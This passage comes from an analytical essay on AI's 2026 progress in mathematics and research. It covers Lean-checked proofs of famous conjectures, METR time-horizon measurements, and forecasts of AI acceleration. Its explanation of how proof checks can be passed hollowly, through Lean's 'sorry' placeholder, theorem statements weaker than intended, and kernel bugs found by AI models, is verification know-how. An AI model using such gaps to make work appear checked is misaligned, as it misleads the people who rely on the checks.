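This was agentic search, the first stage, but it was mistaken for automated science, the third. The mistake was easy to make because "finding a solution" can mean either locating one or working one out. The AI critic Gary Marcus quotes a later explanation from OpenAI's side that the excitement was about helping researchers navigate existing knowledge. Over the following months, AI tools did help move about 100 Erdős problems to the solved list, mostly by finding old papers, though in many cases the models combined existing theorems. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) report in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that in May 2026, AI disproved an Erdős conjecture that had been open for 80 years.

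### What a proof checker does

A proof checker is software that tests whether every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. The proof can use mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems. If a step fails, Lean reports an error, which an agent can read before trying again.

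*The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) gives the example of the theorem that 2 = 2. The real proof takes one step, because everything equals itself. But an author can also write "sorry" in place of the proof, and Lean will treat the goal as met. Mathematicians use the word to mark gaps they plan to fill, so anyone who relies on a finished file has to check that no "sorry" remains.

Lean lets automated science check a proof without a human judging the argument. Like the answer to a BrowseComp question, a proof can be very hard to find but fairly easy to check. Until recently, though, writing a long proof in a form a computer can check took too much work. Hales notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13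 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

People still have to check that the theorem says what it should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives this faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$a^n + b^n \ne c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c \text{ and all } n \ge 3$$

The statement looks right, but in Lean 0 is a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof and still not be the intended theorem.

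Some of the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 have a similar gap. Of the 290 with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might have assumed that it did.

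The kernel can also have bugs. AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of discoveries in Lean and other checkers. Breitner responded by writing con-leche, a checker formally proven unable to accept a false proof. Running several independent checkers also helps, because a faulty proof would have to get past all of them.

### Three results from late 2026

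People chose the problem in each of these three cases, but their share of the remaining work varied:

| | Riemann hypothesis | Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, case of 5 | Minimum spanning trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic | Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and visiting researcher at Google DeepMind | Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song |
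| AI | Claude | A team of agents running an internal version of Gemini 4 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Who found the ideas | Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead | The agents, with guidance from Pagano | The model, almost entirely |
| Who checked the result | Lean, run by dozens of people | Lean, with code written by the agents | The three researchers |

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It says that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to $x$, written $\pi(x)$, can stray from its expected value, $\text{Li}(x)$. For some constant $C$,

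$$|\pi(x) - \text{Li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

Anthropic had asked Claude to try the problem earlier in the year, but that attempt produced only a lesser result. Alpöge released the full proof on 20 November. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge considered a 250,000-page AI-written draft "slop" and held it back, according to *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026).

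The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib already contained a carefully vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) separately found that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel checked all 1,484,729 declarations that the proof needed and found no errors.

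The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture is about factorisation. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If we allow $\sqrt{-5}$, for example, 6 is both $2 \times 3$ and $(1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$. A structure called the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. Its 5-torsion consists of the elements that give the identity when combined with themselves five times. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted its average size across the systems formed with square roots of negative numbers:

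$$\lim_{X \to \infty} \frac{1}{N(X)} \sum_{|D| < X} \left|\text{Cl}(D)[5]\right| = 2$$

Here $D$ is a number that identifies each system, $\text{Cl}(D)[5]$ is the 5-torsion of its class group, and $N(X)$ counts the systems with $|D|$ below $X$. Mathematicians proved the matching result for 3 in 1971. For 5, they couldn't even show that the average had an upper limit, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news report. The best bound, from 2000, allowed the total to grow roughly as $X^{5/4}$, but an average of 2 means the total grows in proportion to $X$.

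Google DeepMind's agents closed that gap in a 191-page paper in early December. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a system called Cogentic generated the arguments and wrote the main theorems in Lean without adding any axioms.

The third result is an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree. Given a set of towns and the cost of each possible road between them, this is the cheapest set of roads that connects every town. On 23 November, Khanna, Putterman and Song published a method that always finds one in linear time, so doubling the number of possible roads roughly doubles the running time. The method uses no random choices, and the problem had been open for decades. According to a November blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely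 generated by AI". They verified, simplified and clarified the argument themselves, so this result depended on human checking.

### How many problems, out of how many attempts

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) tracks how common such results have become, using a list of open problems ranked by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 and eight times the previous record for a full year. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than a proof that something always holds, made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

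The ranking measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, not how hard or important it is. AI companies also have good reason to aim at famous problems. The count leaves out failed attempts, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that for its October release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them, with an average of three hours of computing per result. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of all the problems posed. Few accounts of laboratory successes include the total number of problems attempted. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had come with Lean code.

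### Correct, but how insightful?

A Lean proof meets several of Shi and colleagues' criteria for automated science better than an experiment could. Its argument has no gaps, and anyone with the code and a powerful enough computer can repeat the check. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) says Google DeepMind hasn't yet released the Lean files for the Cohen–Lenstra result, so other people can't yet repeat that check. A theorem with a checked proof is also true, which Shi and colleagues' criteria don't require.

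The mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a result because Lean accepted it is still basically an appeal to authority. That's fair, but most mathematicians also rely on human-written proofs they have never read.

Whether AI proofs provide insight is much more controversial. In September 2026, Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration signed by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories argue that solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for understanding, because it was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then study, simplify and teach. If AI companies use solutions as a benchmark, they may get the solutions without the understanding, much as a model trained on a rubric can raise its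 score without writing better answers. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, adds that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to ask next.

McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, as saying after the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that the Lean code isn't a proof, because a proof has to be intelligible to people and give them insight. This seems to be mostly a disagreement about the word "proof". Mathematicians can now rely on the hypothesis in their own work, whatever we call the code.

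The AI results also show signs of real ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer calls two of OpenAI's October solutions "deeply creative". Both applied a technique from Sauer's earlier papers, but to problems that "could not be farther apart". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) is confident that mathematicians who understand the ideas in the October papers could do all sorts of new things with them. Aaronson, who was answering questions about practical uses rather than responding to Tao's declaration, also wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics.

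They therefore disagree more about the value of a solution that nobody yet understands than about what matters. Radar Digital's *Terence Tao warns of mathematics crisis with AI* (2026) reports Tao's concern that AI is solving problems faster than people can understand the proofs. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao proposes giving less prestige to the first proof of a result and more to "proof digestion", which includes explaining it and finding the right proof.

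Work has begun on simplifying and explaining the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A shorter version, with 76,000 lines, appeared five days after the original, and Rubinstein checked that too. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide's 22 November version had 265 pages but still relied on 13 statements that it didn't prove.

### Credit for earlier work

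Lean checks only a proof's logic, so a proof that copies someone's method without acknowledgement will pass. The Fields medallists complain that companies rush to announce results without leaving time to cite relevant work. One dispute concerned OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours, but in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) points to earlier human research and asks what should count as an AI discovery.

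The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026), which opposed an event where participants would prompt models to solve open problems, also objects to the unpaid work mathematicians have to do after a result is announced, which includes verifying it, explaining it and sometimes discrediting it. Proof checkers should reduce the work of verification, but somebody still has to trace the ideas to their sources. Rubinstein has started to do this for the Riemann proof by listing the published results it uses. Outsiders have less information about OpenAI's October papers, because the company released its prompts for only ten of the proofs. Without the prompts, it's hard to tell how much the people who wrote them contributed.

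### What this means for the order of the stages

These systems may not all be deep research agents. They work through a problem over many steps, but the published accounts give little detail about how much the systems relied on searching the literature and how much they relied on training. A system that only writes and tests proofs is closer to FunSearch than to an agent that browses the web. Either way, the systems automated a large part of the research, though people supplied the questions.

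The Riemann proof fits poorly with the proposed order of stages, in which agents learn to write reliable reports (the second stage) before they make discoveries (the third). Claude helped to prove one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, but the written draft was so poor that Alpöge didn't release it. More generally, agents can now produce theorems that are certainly true, even though their reports still often cite pages that don't support the text.

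This comparison is somewhat unfair to reports. OpenAI's model fully solved only about 6% of the problems it received, so a single attempt at a theorem is much less likely to succeed than a citation is to be accurate. But a proof checker can remove the failures before anyone relies on them, and reports have no equally dependable filter. The citation audits also mostly tested models older than those that produced these proofs, so part of the contrast may be out of date.

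Even so, these results are strong evidence that the proposed order doesn't hold in mathematics. They better fit the rival explanation that agents progress faster where results are easy to check. They are weaker evidence about biology, where testing a hypothesis usually requires slow, noisy experiments.

Mathematicians still need to search the literature to learn whether a result is new. Lean would have accepted GPT-5's ten Erdős solutions if someone had translated them correctly into its language, because a proof doesn't have to be new to be valid. Only that search could show that other people had found them first.

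## Trends and forecasts: how fast the stages have been reached

The proofs of autumn 2026 came much sooner than many experts had expected a year earlier. Shi and colleagues' three stages are also a forecast, but they give an order without dates. Most benchmarks don't help much with dates either. BrowseComp scores, for example, rose from about 50% to more than 90% in 17 months and can't go much higher. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that an agent can complete, which has no upper limit.

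### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. One way to write this curve is

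$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to complete a task and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the agent succeeds half the time, so $h$ is its 50% time horizon. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

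| When METR published it | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a human work week |

The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information and doesn't specify the threshold, though METR normally uses 50%. Faisal also reports that horizons double every 3.6 months, which would be tenfold growth in a year. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or just over threefold growth a year.

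The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. Such intervals are wide because the test has few long tasks. Even after METR (2026) enlarged it in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added much longer tasks. Small choices in the analysis also matter more as a test becomes saturated. When METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake in March, recent models' estimated horizons fell by up to 20%.

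*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the trend depends on the estimates of how long tasks take humans. A systematic error in those estimates could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change how quickly they double.

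But the same proportional increase in task length doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

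Time horizons also don't measure search or report writing well. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check the results. METR doesn't count work as long if it splits easily into independent pieces, such as searching ten million words of text for specific items. A lot of agentic search splits this way, so it would count as many short tasks even if it took a person weeks.

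### What happens at a stricter threshold

An agent that succeeds half the time overall may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This is a problem because users can't tell in advance which group a new task belongs to.

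To find the horizon at a higher success rate $p$, we can rearrange METR's curve:

$$h_p = h \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. If its 50% horizon was 16 hours, the limit of what METR could then measure reliably, these two figures determine the whole curve of success rate against task length. We can also calculate a curve for the work that OpenAI's researchers give their agents, because OpenAI estimated success rates in October of 46% for tasks of 2–4 hours and 35% for tasks of 4–8 hours.

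| Success rate | Mythos Preview on METR's tasks | Agents on OpenAI's research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 16 minutes |
| 90% | 1.2 hours | 5 minutes |
| 95% | 29 minutes | 1.6 minutes |

The lower rows are rough because they extend the curves well beyond the data. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Fithian's finding adds to the uncertainty. If 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard, a tiny change in the success rate can move the horizon from one to the other. Still, an agent that succeeds on half of two-day tasks may be dependable only for tasks of an hour or less.

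*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success. Estimated METR horizons are 33 times as long as the same models' horizons on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as their horizons on Google's. Naam's other figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, close to the 16 minutes above.

The gap probably overstates how much worse agents are at real work. METR's human testers know nothing about a project when they start, so a job that takes them eight hours might take an OpenAI researcher two. Naam's METR figures are also estimates from an index of benchmark scores, not measured horizons. Naam also discusses the objection that researchers may give agents impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would never reach an 80% success rate.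 But METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it, so some of the gap is surely real.

### Dated predictions and what happened

Several forecasts about mathematics and research have now been overtaken by events or come close to it:

| Forecast | When | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% chance (superforecasters) or 8.6% (experts) of a gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2022 | AI reached gold level in July 2025 |
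| 60% chance that AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (median expert) | 2025 | The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
| An intern-level research assistant by September 2026 (OpenAI) | October 2025 | OpenAI declared the goal met on 6 September 2026 |
| A 50% horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 (Cotra) | January 2026 | About a work week by November |
| An 80% horizon of 3.4 hours (experts) or 3.5 (superforecasters) at the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May |

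Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The Olympiad figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which runs such tournaments. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the Millennium Prize forecast, which comes from the institute's panel of experts. The prize covers seven famous problems, six of which were unsolved when the panel answered.

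These forecasts weren't all equally wrong. A 60% chance by 2040 is consistent with the event happening in 2026, although a forecaster who had expected it that soon would presumably have given a higher probability. A 2.3% chance is much harder to defend. Cotra had given a one-in-five chance to a horizon above about 40 hours, so a work week is near the top of the expected range but within it. By March, Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative.

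Forecasters haven't always been too cautious, though. People are more likely to notice predictions that AI has beaten, and the institute singled out the Olympiad because the result was so surprising. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, has had mixed results. Naam calculates that the task lengths it projected are more than 100 times the 80% horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the speed-up of AI research several months ahead of the scenario (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

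Some forecasts still seem too slow to fit the trend. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Starting from 3.1 hours in May, the horizon would reach eight hours in October 2026 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in early 2027 even at the old rate of doubling every seven months. The experts must have either expected progress to slow considerably or placed little trust in the trend.

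### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called two goals "plausible" in an October 2025 livestream: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. The Information attributed the same dates to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

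OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first goal and was making strong progress toward the second. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result. The definition is also easy to meet, because it includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days but sets no required success rate. Extending the curve for OpenAI's tasks gives about a 17% chance of completing a task of three eight-hour days without help. An agent with that success rate would need a lot of supervision, even though it would work quickly.

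Much of OpenAI's evidence is about how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record, but the company's supply of computing had also grown. OpenAI acknowledges that such figures are easy to measure and hard to interpret. The fall in requests for technical help is more persuasive. Several teams that hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments reported lower attendance in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Researchers wouldn't have stopped going unless the agents were solving at least some of their problems.

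The company published more figures in November, which showed that spending had kept rising. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users' agents cost up to $23,000 a day, and quotes OpenAI as saying humans are "still central to AI development".

The 2028 goal is much more demanding. An automated researcher would set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). The intern's success is weak evidence that a system could do this, because somebody else chose and defined the intern's tasks.

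### A judgement from July 2026

In the July version of their survey, which covered developments up to June 2026, Kong and colleagues concluded that AI was still fragile on truly novel ideas, research-level experiments and scientific judgement. Four months later, their conclusion about novel ideas was clearly out of date in mathematics, where AI had settled dozens of prominent open problems, some with methods that specialists called creative.

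Their conclusion about experiments has held up better. OpenAI's agents still failed most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that researchers gave them, and the best agents met only about 40% of the criteria when choosing a laboratory's next experiment. Their conclusion about judgement also has new support. Kinniment and colleagues added open-ended tasks to METR's tests in November. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

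The proofs contradict the survey's claim about novelty. They do fit its finding that AI does best on structured tasks with checkable output, because proving a famous conjecture is an extremely well-defined task.

### Forecasts about discovery and about AGI

Two surveys from 2026 asked about very different milestones, so their widely differing forecasts of how soon AI will do high-level intellectual work may not conflict. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) asked US adults and Anthropic's staff about a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI).

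| | Anthropic's surveys | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| When | August 2026 | 20 April to 11 May 2026 |
| Who | 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff | A panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public |
| Event | AI is able to make a Nobel-level discovery | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Form of the forecast | Whether it will happen by 2030 | The chance before 2100, then the year if it does happen |
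| Result | Yes: 39% of adults, 91% of responding staff | Median year: 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

The dates and sample sizes for Anthropic's surveys come from *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report.

A Nobel-level discovery needs only one success in one field. The institute's definition of AGI requires an advantage on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation, from accounting to counselling. The system must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Automated science could therefore reach the first milestone without getting close to the second, and a person could expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and AGI in 2050 without contradiction.

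The AGI dates are also easy to misread because they are conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Multiplying the two medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050:

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$$

The experts answered before the autumn's proofs appeared. The experts in the institute's earlier survey also disagreed widely, which a median does not show. Murphy and colleagues found that this disagreement accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts.

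Anthropic's staff have commercial reasons to be more optimistic than the public, and optimists may have been more likely to take a job there. But staff also know things that most people don't. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of staff. Sacher and colleagues found little difference in how the two groups link AI's progress to unemployment, so the disagreement seems to be mainly about what AI will be able to do. The term "Nobel-level" is also vague. Some respondents might think the proof of the Riemann hypothesis already qualifies, while others might require a new drug.

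### Whether to extrapolate

The simplest argument for extrapolating is that it has worked fairly well. METR's data have fitted an exponential curve since 2019, and in several of the cases above, people who expected a slowdown would have made better predictions by extrapolating.

A more ambitious argument is that progress will speed up because AI is now doing AI research. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary, capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

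A simplified version shows why compounding matters so much. Suppose that every time AI advances by what used to be a year's progress, the pace doubles. If the next such step takes six months, the one after it takes three, and so on:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \cdots = 1 \text{ year}$$

If the pattern continued, an unlimited number of steps would fit into a single year. That is impossible, so the pattern has to break, but people disagree about how soon.

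Outsiders can't easily evaluate the evidence for the doubling. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause.

Bottlenecks are the main reason to expect a slowdown. If AI makes a share $s$ of the work $k$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

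$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

The overall speed-up can't exceed $1/(1-s)$, however large $k$ becomes, so a twofold speed-up requires AI to have sped up at least half of the work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest views about bottlenecks, but that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still become a problem later. OpenAI expects a similar problem, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time.

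In biology the limit is much tighter. If a round of experiments takes 30 days and the cells need 27 of them to grow, an agent that instantly does everything else makes the round only 1.11 times as fast. The agent may still reduce the number of rounds by choosing better experiments. But nobody can extrapolate that benefit from software tasks, where an agent can rerun its code within minutes.

Companies also choose which proofs and laboratory findings to announce, so a growing number of announcements could reflect more attempts as well as better agents. OpenAI's 372 released results came from about 4,000 problems, but without a comparable count from a year earlier, nobody can calculate how fast the success rate is rising.

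Saturated tests can miss further progress. BrowseComp's flat scores in late 2026 don't mean search agents stopped improving, and METR's old test could have missed real gains above 16 hours. METR's new tasks should help, but each extension of the test makes it harder to compare new results with old ones.

The main question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other work. If it carries over well, the software trend is a reasonable guide to how agents will improve at writing reports and choosing research questions, though with a delay. If it carries over poorly, agents could have time horizons of months in programming and still design evaluations that nobody wants to use. METR's judgement tasks are a good way to test this, but they are new, and it will take more than one round of results to show a trend.
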